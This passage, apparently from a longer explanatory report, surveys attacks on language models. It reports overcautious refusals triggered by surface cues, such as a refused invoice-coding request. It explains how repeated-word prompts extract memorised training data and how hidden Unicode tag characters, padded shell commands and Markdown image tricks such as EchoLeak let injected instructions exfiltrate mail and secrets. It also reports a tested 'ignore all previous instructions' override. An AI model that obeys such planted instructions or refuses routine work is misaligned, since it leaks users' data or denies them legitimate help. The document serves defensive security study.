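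The evidence for OpenAI's models is much weaker. According to the abstract, the method bypasses refusals in GPT-4o, but the test in the paper used GPT-4o-mini and a single request, for advice on how to "bomb an interview". The training data labels this as a request to refuse, although "bomb" here only means doing badly. GPT-4o-mini answered it in the harmless pattern. Many assistants would reasonably answer it in any pattern, so this doesn't show that the method would work for dangerous requests.

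### Later evidence on cause and remedy

No direct replication of the study seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest support is *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which studied Tülu 3, a model whose developers published all its post-training data. About 250 of its training examples taught it to reject false premises in questions, such as one about when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected true premises. Given a question in the same form about Benjamin Franklin and the lightning rod, it replied that Franklin had not invented the device.

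Murray and colleagues then trained models with different numbers of these examples. False denials became rarer when the researchers removed examples, and also when they added questions in the same form with true premises. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. Because the researchers changed the data directly, this is good evidence that the data caused the false denials.

They also put 1,500 logic questions into the style of another part of Tülu 3's training data, which calls for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2, a model from a different developer, changed little.

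The cues in these experiments were question forms, layout and vocabulary, which are broader than sequences of parts of speech. The team also found misplaced behaviour in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. The search tool targeted such failures, so its results are weak evidence of how often users encounter them. The team could trace causes only where the training data was public.

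Sonnet's refusal is the reverse of the safety test, because surface features triggered an unwarranted refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes such errors to refusal training. The harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to refuse in response to those too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds that stock refusal phrases in the training answers can also make a model more sensitive to superficial cues.

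None of this means that models only match patterns. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) presents tasks, similar to invented languages, where the content of an instruction explains the models' answers better than the statistics of its words do. Its argument is consistent with models using patterns, and is about how abstract those patterns are.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and rely on likely meaning over grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses. With one or two levels of nesting, models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. From the third level on, they did better on the plausible ones, and the gap grew with each level. If a heavily nested sentence states that a patient cured a doctor, a model may well report that the doctor cured the patient. The shortcut Shaib and colleagues found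 is therefore better understood as one of several.

They suggest using more varied grammar in the training data within each subject, so that no template identifies a subject by itself, but they did not test this. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on unlearning, a procedure meant to remove particular data from a trained model. They made a Llama 2 model forget the full names of invented authors, then trained it further on harmless text. Training on questions about other authors' names, in the same sentence form, brought the forgotten names back far more readily than training on different questions about the forgotten authors.

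The team then repeated the unlearning with each question phrased differently. After 50 steps, further training no longer brought the names back. The varied questions also did less damage to the rest of the model's knowledge. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity by counting the single-character edits that turn one sentence into another, so their result reflects shared words as well as shared grammar. The leak also requires someone to retrain the model, which the user of an ordinary chatbot can't do. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models is more exposed, because a filter that searches for the deleted names would miss the questions that bring them back.

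## Repeated words that make a model recite training data

In 2023, users could sometimes recover text that ChatGPT had memorised, without retraining it, by asking it to repeat a word forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some passages came word for word from its training data, including people's phone numbers and e-mail addresses.

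Nasr, Carlini and colleagues first reported the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Nasr, Rando and colleagues presented a revised study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The attack used an odd form of input to expose personal data from the model's training, but it gave no access to anyone's account.

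### What counts as memorised

A passage is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. Discoverable memorisation is easier to test for, but the tester needs a copy of the training data. The tester gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it supplies the rest.

The two measures overlap only partly. Nasr and colleagues had a list of 5,010 passages that GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, could complete when given their openings. Prompting the model with random Wikipedia snippets recovered 1,799 of those passages, plus 618 that the completion test had missed.

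Nobody outside OpenAI can search ChatGPT's training data to check whether the model memorised a phone number or invented a plausible one. The researchers therefore merged four large public collections of web text, which other developers had used for training, into a nine-terabyte index. The index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so a program can find a passage roughly as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The researchers counted an output as memorised only if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 38 words) that exactly matched text in the index. To set this threshold, they checked news articles written after the collections were compiled. Apart from quotations, the articles never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with the older text, so the researchers doubled that number.

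Such a long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though some of the recovered text was predictable, such as a list of countries in alphabetical order. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them online, but the index contained only 70.

A verbatim match can still mislead if the prompt supplied the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reproduces an earlier test in which a model output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The paper recommends also running every such test on comparable text from outside the training data. The repeated-word attack largely avoids this problem because its prompt contains no passage for the model to copy.

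### What the attack recovered

Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries and recovered 27,171 distinct passages from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). The preprint had reported more than 10,000. The passages included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, code and a website's terms of service more than 4,000 characters long.

More than 93% of the passages appeared only once in the output, which suggests that further queries would have found many new ones. The preprint's statistical estimate of the total is at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. The researchers think the true amount is closer to a gigabyte of text, but that figure assumes ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at roughly the rate GPT-Neo did.

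The share of outputs containing personal information depends on which details are counted. For the preprint, the team searched 15,000 outputs for contact details, social media names, and names with birth dates, then looked these up in the index. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. For the published version, they counted only phone numbers and e-mail addresses, which automatic tools detected in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5%. Both figures describe outputs from the attack. Ordinary ChatGPT answers would have contained such details far less often.

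The details that the team confirmed were already on the web, because the index consisted of web text. Disclosing them can still do harm, because a model trained on an old copy of a page can output someone's phone number years after she took the page down. But an attacker couldn't use this method to request a particular person's details, because he couldn't control which passage the model returned.

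All 12 open models that the team tested also sometimes stopped repeating the word, which the researchers call divergence, but the models almost never went on to recite training data. LLaMA 65B recited memorised text in less than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs, yet these contained text from only 23 training documents. So divergence alone doesn't make a model recite training data. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same text many times, which is known to increase memorisation, but OpenAI has not published the details that would settle this.

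### How alignment training hid the problem

Before the attack, ChatGPT seemed to have memorised very little. When the researchers gave it random snippets of text to continue, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.09% to 1.4% for nine open models. The repeated-word attack raised ChatGPT's rate about 150-fold, to roughly 3%.

The researchers argue that alignment training had concealed the memorised text without removing it. They tested this on the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already recited. When given all but the last 50 tokens of a passage, ChatGPT completed it exactly in only 3.5% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, completed 75%. A tester who relied on ChatGPT's normal behaviour would have concluded that it had not memorised most of these passages.

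Nasr and colleagues added a second test for the published version. They fine-tuned chat models, meaning that they trained them further on a small set of examples, so that the models would continue a text instead of answering it. They then measured how much of the output consisted of memorised passages, leaving out any that were in the new training examples:

| Model | Chat version | Chat version after fine-tuning | Related model without chat training |
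|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 16.87% | 2.48% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 11.35% | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 1.44% | 4.11% |

The examples for this fine-tuning were passages that ChatGPT had already leaked, so the training may have taught the models to favour memorised text as well as to stop chatting. That would explain why GPT-3.5 leaked more after fine-tuning than the related non-chat model did. With ordinary documents as examples, the rates still rose for all three models, but by less, to 4.27% for GPT-3.5, 4.8% for GPT-4 and 0.12% for Llama 2.

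These tests show convincingly that the model still contained the text, but they tell us less about which part of the training hid it. A chat model learns to refuse certain requests, but it also learns to treat every input as a message that needs an answer, which alone would prevent many recitations. For example, a chatbot given half a sentence from an encyclopaedia is more likely to ask what the user wants than to finish the article.

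*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post by the researchers, notes that people had probably spent more than a billion hours with the chatbot, apparently without anyone noticing how readily it could emit training data. The researchers recommend testing the base model (before alignment training), the aligned model and the complete product. They acknowledge that a base model trained on the whole internet can write hate speech, and that this alone doesn't make the finished chatbot unsafe, because alignment training is meant to prevent it. But testing the base model does show a developer what private text could leak, which the chat model's normal responses concealed in this case.

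### Why repetition derails a model

The preprint found that the attack on ChatGPT worked only with words that are a single token. In the Instruct model, the probability of continuing to repeat such a word fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions.

Nasr and colleagues suspected that a repeated word affects a model the way the start of a new document does. During pretraining, developers join many documents with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. In LLaMA 7B, the internal values for a repeated token did come to resemble those for the marker at the beginning of a text.

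*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mechanism that could produce this resemblance. It involves attention, the model's weighing of tokens, which also seemed to go wrong with vertical text. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives far more attention than its meaning warrants. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when nothing in the text is especially relevant, the sink can take the surplus with little effect on the result. Models seem to need attention sinks to write fluently.

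To create the sink, the model must distinguish the first token from the rest. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first can attend only to itself. In Llama 2, the first attention layer uses this difference to mark the first token. One or two neurons in an early layer then respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's internal representation, which attract attention in later layers.

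Repeating one word many times defeats this method of identifying the first token. Suppose a prompt has *k* tokens of instructions followed by *n* copies of a word, and the last copy attends equally to every token. The instructions then receive *k*/(*k* + *n*) of its attention, which is 50% for ten tokens and ten copies but 1% for ten tokens and 990 copies. Real attention is uneven, but Yona and colleagues prove that this share still approaches zero as *n* grows, because attention scores can differ only by a limited amount. The last copy ends up attending almost entirely to tokens identical to itself, so the layer can no longer distinguish it from a token that stands alone. The layer then marks the copies as first tokens, which gives the model many attention sinks instead of one.

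The researchers checked this by switching off the responsible neurons in four open models from the Llama and Mistral families. The unusually large values shrank for both the true first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same neurons produce the large values in both cases.

Attention sinks explain why a model diverges better than they explain why it leaks training data. Yona and colleagues say that the route from attention sinks to recited training data "remains unclear". Their main example of a leak is a passage about 3D printing that paraphrases a web page in the training data and would fail the 50-token test. In the original study, LLaMA 7B also diverged without emitting training data. To leak, a model probably has to diverge and also have memorised a lot of text that it can readily reproduce. The first layer worked in this particular way only in Llama 2, and some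 words created no sinks however often they were repeated.

### Filters and a repair inside the model

Nasr's team told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published it 90 days later. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), a post by two members of Dropbox's security research team, reported that OpenAI had by then begun to block prompts that repeated a single token. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reported that ChatGPT also warned users that asking it to repeat a word might breach its terms of service, although the terms did not explicitly forbid this.

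Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter missed repeated phrases of more than one token. They reported this to OpenAI on 24 January 2024, and within five days the filter blocked those too. OpenAI confirmed that the flaw let users extract training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the published examples are weaker than the original ones. GPT-3.5 reproduced parts of a software manual, with no more than 43 matching tokens in any sentence. GPT-4's example was not sensitive data but a Bible passage, which it reproduced inexactly.

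The Dropbox finding illustrates the distinction that *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* drew between an exploit and the vulnerability behind it. A filter against repetition stops one exploit, but the model still has the memorised text and can still diverge. Yona and colleagues found that certain groups of different tokens also create attention sinks, and a filter for exact repetition would miss them. They did not measure how often this leads to a leak.

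Their own repair holds the sink-creating neuron at its normal level for every token after the first, so that the model no longer treats repeated words as the start of a text. In the printed examples, a repaired Llama model kept repeating the word as asked. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the scores of three repaired models changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points. One of them, a Mistral model, scored slightly lower on all five.

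A developer could apply such a repair with little effort, but only after finding the right neurons in its own model. The researchers acknowledge that the repair doesn't fully remove the weakness, and they didn't measure whether it reduces leaks of training data. It also doesn't prevent the fine-tuning attack, which requires no repetition.

Reducing memorisation would help against both attacks. One method is to remove duplicate documents before training, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The researchers compared two pairs of Pythia models, trained with and without the duplicates, and found almost no benefit from removing them. The larger model emitted slightly more memorised text when trained without the duplicates (0.60% of tokens instead of 0.55%). The researchers attribute this to the coarse removal procedure, which left many repeated passages in place.

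### Extraction from later models

Language models still commonly memorise training data, but the amount varies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. These are averages for particular models and procedures, and a person can't use them to find out whether a model has memorised her address.

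*Extracting books from production language models* provides more recent evidence about commercial systems, from experiments run in August and September 2025 that used Best-of-N jailbreaking on some models. It concludes that extraction remains a risk despite safeguards in the models and the systems around them. GPT-4.1 was fairly resistant. Extraction took many more attempts than with another model, 20 times as many in one example, and GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue after the researchers had recovered 4.0% of a book nearly verbatim.

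Developers have since replaced these models, and there seems to be no published test of the repeated-word attack on the flagship models of autumn 2026. Results for books are also a poor guide to personal data, because a popular novel may appear in the training data many times, in full and in quotations, while a private phone number may appear once. But a model can evidently give out such a number without any attack, as Gemini did with the Israeli engineer's.

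## Invisible characters, padded commands and formatted links that leaked data

An assistant connected to someone's mailbox or laptop can leak far more specific data than the repeated-word attack did, such as a recent login code. In 2024 and 2025, security researchers disclosed three flaws that allowed this. Two were in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and one was in Gemini CLI. All three attacks began with prompt injection, but the attacks could send data out only because of weaknesses in the ordinary software that surrounds the model and displays links, checks commands and loads images.

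### Characters that software reads but does not display

Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, gives every character a number called a code point. Some code points have no shape of their own and only affect the characters around them. A zero-width joiner, for example, can combine several emoji into one picture of a family. When such a character has nothing to act on, most programs display nothing. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and formatting code points had no visible effect when tested in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, though some may show up in other programs.

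The best-known attacks use "tag" characters. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) describes these as invisible copies of the characters in ASCII, the early standard for English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Unicode has deprecated their original use, but a few emoji still need them. Tags should follow an emoji and select a variant of it, such as a particular flag, according to *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses.

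A tokenizer processes code points, not the text as displayed on screen. Unless another program removes the tag characters first, the tokenizer converts them into tokens, and some models have evidently learned which letters they correspond to. A restaurant menu can therefore contain a whole sentence between two words that the diner can't see. Researchers call this technique ASCII smuggling, and it can hide instructions in a model's input or private data in its output.

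### Copilot's clickable links

The security researcher Johann Rehberger used tag characters to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an attack he describes in *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The attacker sends the victim an e-mail, or shares a document with her, that contains instructions for Copilot. When she asks Copilot about it, Copilot reads the instructions and follows them. It searches for another e-mail without asking her and writes that e-mail's contents into a web link as tag characters.

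The victim saw a harmless-looking link and a suggestion to click it. When someone opens a link, the browser sends the full address, including anything added to the end, to the server that hosts the page. A click therefore sent the e-mail to the attacker, who could turn the tag characters back into normal text. Rehberger demonstrated this with sales figures and one-time login codes for the messaging service Slack. In principle, the attack could reach any e-mail or document that Copilot could find on the victim's behalf.

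Rehberger needed the user to click because Microsoft had already blocked an easier method. In 2023 he had found that Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot, loaded images automatically and could leak data that way.

Rehberger reported the problem with tag characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the case as low severity the next day. The rating was understandable because invisible text in an answer reveals nothing by itself, but it did not account for what the text could do when combined with automatic searches and clickable links. On 10 February he sent Microsoft a demonstration of the complete attack, and three days later the company opened an internal case. By early July his test no longer worked. He presented the flaw at a conference on 24 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* dates his blog post to 26 August.

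Rehberger had advised Microsoft to prevent Copilot from interpreting or displaying tag characters, from using tools automatically and, ideally, from displaying links at all. Copilot apparently stopped displaying links, but Microsoft didn't answer when he asked what else it had changed. Prompt injection remained possible. Rehberger demonstrated the theft to Microsoft and reported no cases of criminals using the technique.

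### Tests on later products

In 2025 the security company FireTail tested six assistants to see whether they would read tag characters. According to Cyber Security News, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove them, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. FireTail (2026) then tested a related technique that hides text in an emoji:

| Assistant | Tag characters, 2025 | Text hidden in an emoji, January 2026 |
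|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Vulnerable on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| ChatGPT | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Claude | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Copilot | Not vulnerable | Not tested |
| Meta's assistant | Not tested | Not vulnerable |

These tests measured whether hidden text reached the model and affected its answer, which falls well short of stealing data. But it could be the first step toward theft if the assistant has access to private accounts. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" to the victim but contains additional text that Gemini reads.

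FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google replied that it would take no action. According to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*, Google considered the problem social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person rather than breaking into a system. FireTail's chief executive answered that reducing such deception also makes users safer. He suggested that organisations consider switching off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Google Calendar. Google's argument is weak where an assistant reads an invitation on its own, because the user has no chance to notice the deception.

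A result for one product doesn't necessarily hold for another that uses the same model. FireTail found that Claude was not vulnerable to tag characters, but in early 2026 Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to follow instructions written in them. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes the experiment. A skill is a folder of written instructions that teaches an agent to do a new task, and programmers share skills online. Rehberger added invisible instructions to a copy of a skill that gives security advice. When he used the skill, Claude Code ran a command as the hidden text directed. He had switched on automatic approval for commands; a user who had left it off would have had a chance to stop this one.

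On 10 February 2026, Claude Code began to detect the invisible text and refuse, though Rehberger couldn't tell whether Anthropic had done this deliberately. Anthropic's website claude.ai still had no such protection for skills when he checked. He also searched two public collections of skills and found no clearly malicious instructions written in invisible characters. Most of the invisible characters he found belonged to emoji, and a few to tests for security scanners.

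Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how readily models follow hidden text when they have no filter in front of them. He gave five models 30 trivia questions, each with a concealed instruction to reply with a different answer. Some prompts also explained how to decode the hidden text, and in half the tests the model could write and run Python code. An output counted as a success for the attack if it contained only the hidden answer. Averaged over all the prompts with hidden text, the success rates were:

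| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The code tool helps because a short program can easily decode characters that a model struggles to decode token by token. The explanation matters more than it appears from the averages. Without the tool or any explanation, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rate rose to between 0% and 11%, and with both, the most susceptible models reached 98% to 100%.

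Graves concludes that an attacker who controls only a document would rarely succeed, because he couldn't tell the model how to decode the hidden text. This may be too optimistic. Rehberger's e-mail to Copilot contained a worked example of the encoding he wanted in the reply, and an attacker might be able to put a similar explanation for hidden text into a document. But part of that explanation would have to be visible, which would give the user or a filter something to notice.

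The type of invisible character also mattered. With the code tool and an explanation, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters, but only 48% to 68% of those written in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenizers or the training data explain this, but he didn't test it.

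He also replaced the plain request with an order to ignore all previous instructions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often, which suggests that their training had made them resist this wording. Claude Sonnet 4 complied more often (59.6%, compared with 43.7% for the plain request), but the comparison is unfair because every prompt with the order fully explained the encoding, while many of the plain requests explained it only partly or not at all.

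*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) tested chat products up to July 2026 and found higher success without any explanation. The paper used tag characters for a benign purpose. A teacher adds an invisible request to an assignment, and if a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the reply includes a code phrase that shows the student used one. The researchers tried this 12 times on each model. Six of the 13 configurations never produced the phrase, either because software had removed the characters or because the model did not act on them. Claude and Gemini were among the models that followed the request most often.

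Several factors could explain the large difference from Graves's results. The models were newer, and the hidden request was polite and didn't conflict with the visible task. A model might well add a reminder about academic honesty but refuse to search someone's mailbox. The published ratings also combine the team's own 12 trials with vendors' announcements and other people's reports, so they are only a rough guide to any one product.

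### Removing the invisible characters

The direct fix is to remove tag characters from everything the model reads and writes. This is more reliable than cleaning up scrambled spelling, because a program can delete invisible characters without guessing and recover exactly the text the user saw. Ideally, the program deletes them before a filter checks the text, so that the filter and the model receive the same version.

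Removing tag characters breaks very little, though a Scottish flag emoji, which depends on them, would turn into a plain black flag. Zero-width characters are harder to deal with because, as Graves points out, several Indian scripts and many emoji need them. He recommends removing only the patterns used to encode messages. Rehberger's scanner is similar and treats a long unbroken run of tag characters as much more serious than a few scattered ones.

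An AI application has to remove invisible characters itself, because other programs pass them along. Aiersilan and colleagues report that their hidden text survived copying through Word, Google Docs, PDF files, Slack and e-mail. But the blogging software WordPress seems to remove invisible tag characters, according to Language Log.

Removing every invisible character would have fixed only part of the vulnerability in Copilot, because the model could still have written a stolen e-mail into a link in ordinary letters. An attentive user might have noticed the strange address, but many people click links without reading them.

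### The padded command in Gemini CLI

Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI worked with ordinary characters. The attacker publishes a software project with instructions in its README, the file that normally introduces a project. The instructions sit deep in the file's licence text, where the victim is unlikely to see them. The victim downloads the project and asks Gemini to explain the code.

Gemini CLI can run commands on the victim's computer, but it normally asks first. To avoid being asked repeatedly, a user can approve a program for the rest of the session. The attack exploited this in two steps. First, it got Gemini to request a harmless text search for the project's setup instructions. Many programmers would approve the search program for the whole session, since a first search often fails to find what they want.

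Gemini then issued a longer command line that began with the same search program but also contained a second command. Gemini CLI's check was too superficial to detect the second command, so it treated the whole line as another search and ran it without asking. The second command sent the victim's environment variables, including any passwords in them, to the attacker's server.

Gemini CLI displayed the commands it ran, so the victim might have discovered the theft afterwards and changed her passwords. To prevent this, Tracebit put a large amount of blank space in the middle of the command, so that the display showed the search and its results but not the part after the space. That hidden part could also have deleted files or given the attacker lasting access to the machine. The user had typed only a question about the code and an approval.

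Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, and Tracebit reported the flaw two days later. Google first rated the report fairly low, then raised the rating sharply on 23 July. It released the repaired version, 0.1.14, on 25 July, and Tracebit published its findings on 28 July. During that month, several other people independently discovered at least the weak check on commands.

Tracebit described a demonstration and no real victims, but victims would have been hard to identify. Gemini CLI's logs seemed to record what users typed but not the model's replies or the commands it ran, so programmers would have had to search their old projects for suspicious instructions to find out whether they had lost anything.

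In the repaired version, the same attack produces a request that shows the full malicious command, and the user must approve each additional program in it. The repair works even if the model still follows the planted instructions, but it depends on the user reading each request before approving it. Someone who has already approved thirty harmless requests that day may not read the next one carefully.

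Google said its security model relied on sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. But Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default and displayed a warning in red. Tracebit also examined OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, which did not appear to be vulnerable. Both checked commands more thoroughly, and their models seemed less likely to follow the planted instructions.

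### EchoLeak

Rehberger's attack required Copilot users to click a link. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack got past four protections.

The attack starts with an e-mail, which anyone outside the victim's organisation can send. Microsoft's filter was supposed to detect prompt injection, but the e-mail's instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. That made them hard to distinguish from the requests to compile or send things that fill ordinary business e-mails.

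The victim doesn't have to open the e-mail. When an employee asks Copilot a question, the application searches her mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Aim Labs made the e-mail long and included many workplace topics so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it for all sorts of questions. For a question about parental leave, Copilot might retrieve both the company's policy and the attacker's e-mail.

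The model then followed the instructions to pick the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address. The context could include the chat history and any e-mails, documents or Teams messages that Copilot had retrieved. The attack couldn't expose anything Copilot hadn't retrieved, so what leaked depended partly on the victim's question.

Copilot's second protection removed links to outside websites from its answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that offers more than one way to write a link. The protection caught the usual form but missed one that puts the address elsewhere in the text. At this stage, the attack would have worked if the victim had clicked the link.

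Aim Labs then had Copilot produce an image in the same notation. To display an image, a browser requests it from the address where it is stored, so the request would have carried the stolen data to the attacker. A third protection, a content security policy, blocked the request. The policy lists the sites from which a web page may load material, and the attacker's server was not on the list.

However, the list included Microsoft's own services, and a Teams service on it would fetch material from any address it received. The image's address pointed to that service and contained the attacker's address, with the stolen data attached. The victim's browser contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server passed the request on to the attacker. An earlier version of the attack that went through SharePoint had required the victim to accept an invitation.

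Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have led the victim to the e-mail, but it followed the instructions not to mention the message. She would have seen an answer, perhaps with a broken image in it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that nothing she saw would have indicated that data had leaked.

The public catalogue of software flaws lists the attack as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the American National Vulnerability Database. Both judged that an outsider could easily carry out the attack and expose highly confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could also alter some data.

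Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, but the term refers to the product, not to a theft. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral also call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused data exfiltration from a production system. Rehberger had already done this in 2024, so the claim seems right only for attacks that need no particular action from the victim.

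### Blocking automatic requests

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to do anything. The company and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft hasn't described the repair in detail. According to Reddy and Gujral, the company reportedly now removes images and the overlooked form of link from outside material, and has added options that block Copilot from reading outside messages in some situations. Blocking those messages makes users safer, but Copilot then can't summarise an e-mail from a client.

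A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published an account of its general approach, which distinguishes two types of defence. A probabilistic defence, such as a filter for suspicious e-mails, makes an attack less likely to work. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible. After Rehberger's report on exfiltration through images, it began to block that method deterministically, along with some untrusted links.

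EchoLeak showed how narrow such a guarantee can be. The rule that removed links and the list of permitted sites were both deterministic, and both worked as written. They still failed, because the rule didn't cover every way of writing a link and the list included a service that forwarded requests elsewhere.

A stricter design would not load any image whose address the model had written. Copilot would lose little without decorative web images in its answers, and a user who wants one can ask for it. For links, the interface could show the full address and ask the user before opening it, although a long address ending in encoded data looks much like those used by ordinary shops and newsletters.

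Checkmarx, a software security company, reported the same weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Chat and Google's Gemini, which could both leak data through image requests. By 2026, Willison's blog had 45 posts about exfiltration attacks. One covers Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks. Willison had admired the design, but the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap and used it to extract private information.

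Blocking images and links also doesn't stop leaks through tools that can send data. An agent that can write to a public GitHub repository could publish a secret there, and Trail of Bits' demonstration used a tool call to send out the calendar entries. Microsoft adds that an attacker who can observe whether the assistant used a certain tool may not need to receive a message. Planted instructions could make the assistant use that tool only when the answer to some question is yes, which leaks one bit at a time.

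## Images that show different text when shrunk

The instructions in Trail of Bits' picture became readable only after software shrank it. Researchers have known about this effect since 2019. The first attacks fooled programs that label photographs, and defences followed within a year. The AI products that Trail of Bits attacked in 2025 were still vulnerable.

### How software shrinks an image

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a greyscale image, each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. Software often shrinks images, for instance when people send them by messenger or post them online (TU Braunschweig press release, 2020). AI products shrink them because a model accepts only certain sizes, or because a smaller image takes less computing.

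The shrinking method that takes the least computation keeps some pixels and drops the rest. For example, a program could reduce a row of 12 pixels to 3 by keeping every fourth one. The other nine could have any value without affecting the result. In two dimensions, the program skips rows as well as columns, so it keeps only 1 pixel in 16. A 3-by-3 copy of a 12-by-12 image therefore depends on only 9 of the original 144 pixels.

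In a light grey area, the one pixel in 16 that the program keeps could be black, while the others have the value 200. The average brightness is 187.5, so a person sees a slightly darker grey from a normal distance, but the small copy is solid black.

If the program averages each block of 16 pixels instead, changing one pixel by 160 moves the average by only 160/16 = 10, which is hard to notice. To move the average by 160, an attacker would need to change the pixels by a total of 2,560. Each pixel can change by at most 255, so the attacker would have to alter at least 11 of the 16, and the change would show in the large image too.

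The black copy is an example of aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart form a pattern that differs from the original. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. Trail of Bits compares it to grabbing pieces of a patterned ribbon at regular intervals as someone pulls it past you. If the pattern changes faster than you can grab, the pieces may form a different pattern. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, you can reliably reconstruct a signal only if you sample it at least twice as often as its fastest component repeats. A program that reads every fourth pixel samples far too rarely to capture a pattern of dots one pixel wide.

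Most software offers several methods of shrinking an image, which differ in how many original pixels they use for each new one. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies a single pixel, as in the example. Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of a 2-by-2 group, and bicubic scaling takes one of a 4-by-4 group, with the pixels near the centre counting most. Area scaling averages the whole block that the new pixel replaces, with equal weights.

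If the original is *s* times as wide and as tall as the copy, and the method reads a window *w* pixels wide for each new pixel, then the share of the original that influences the copy is at most (*w*/*s*)². For windows of fixed size, this gives:

| Method | Window | Image reduced to a quarter of its width and height | Image reduced to an eighth |
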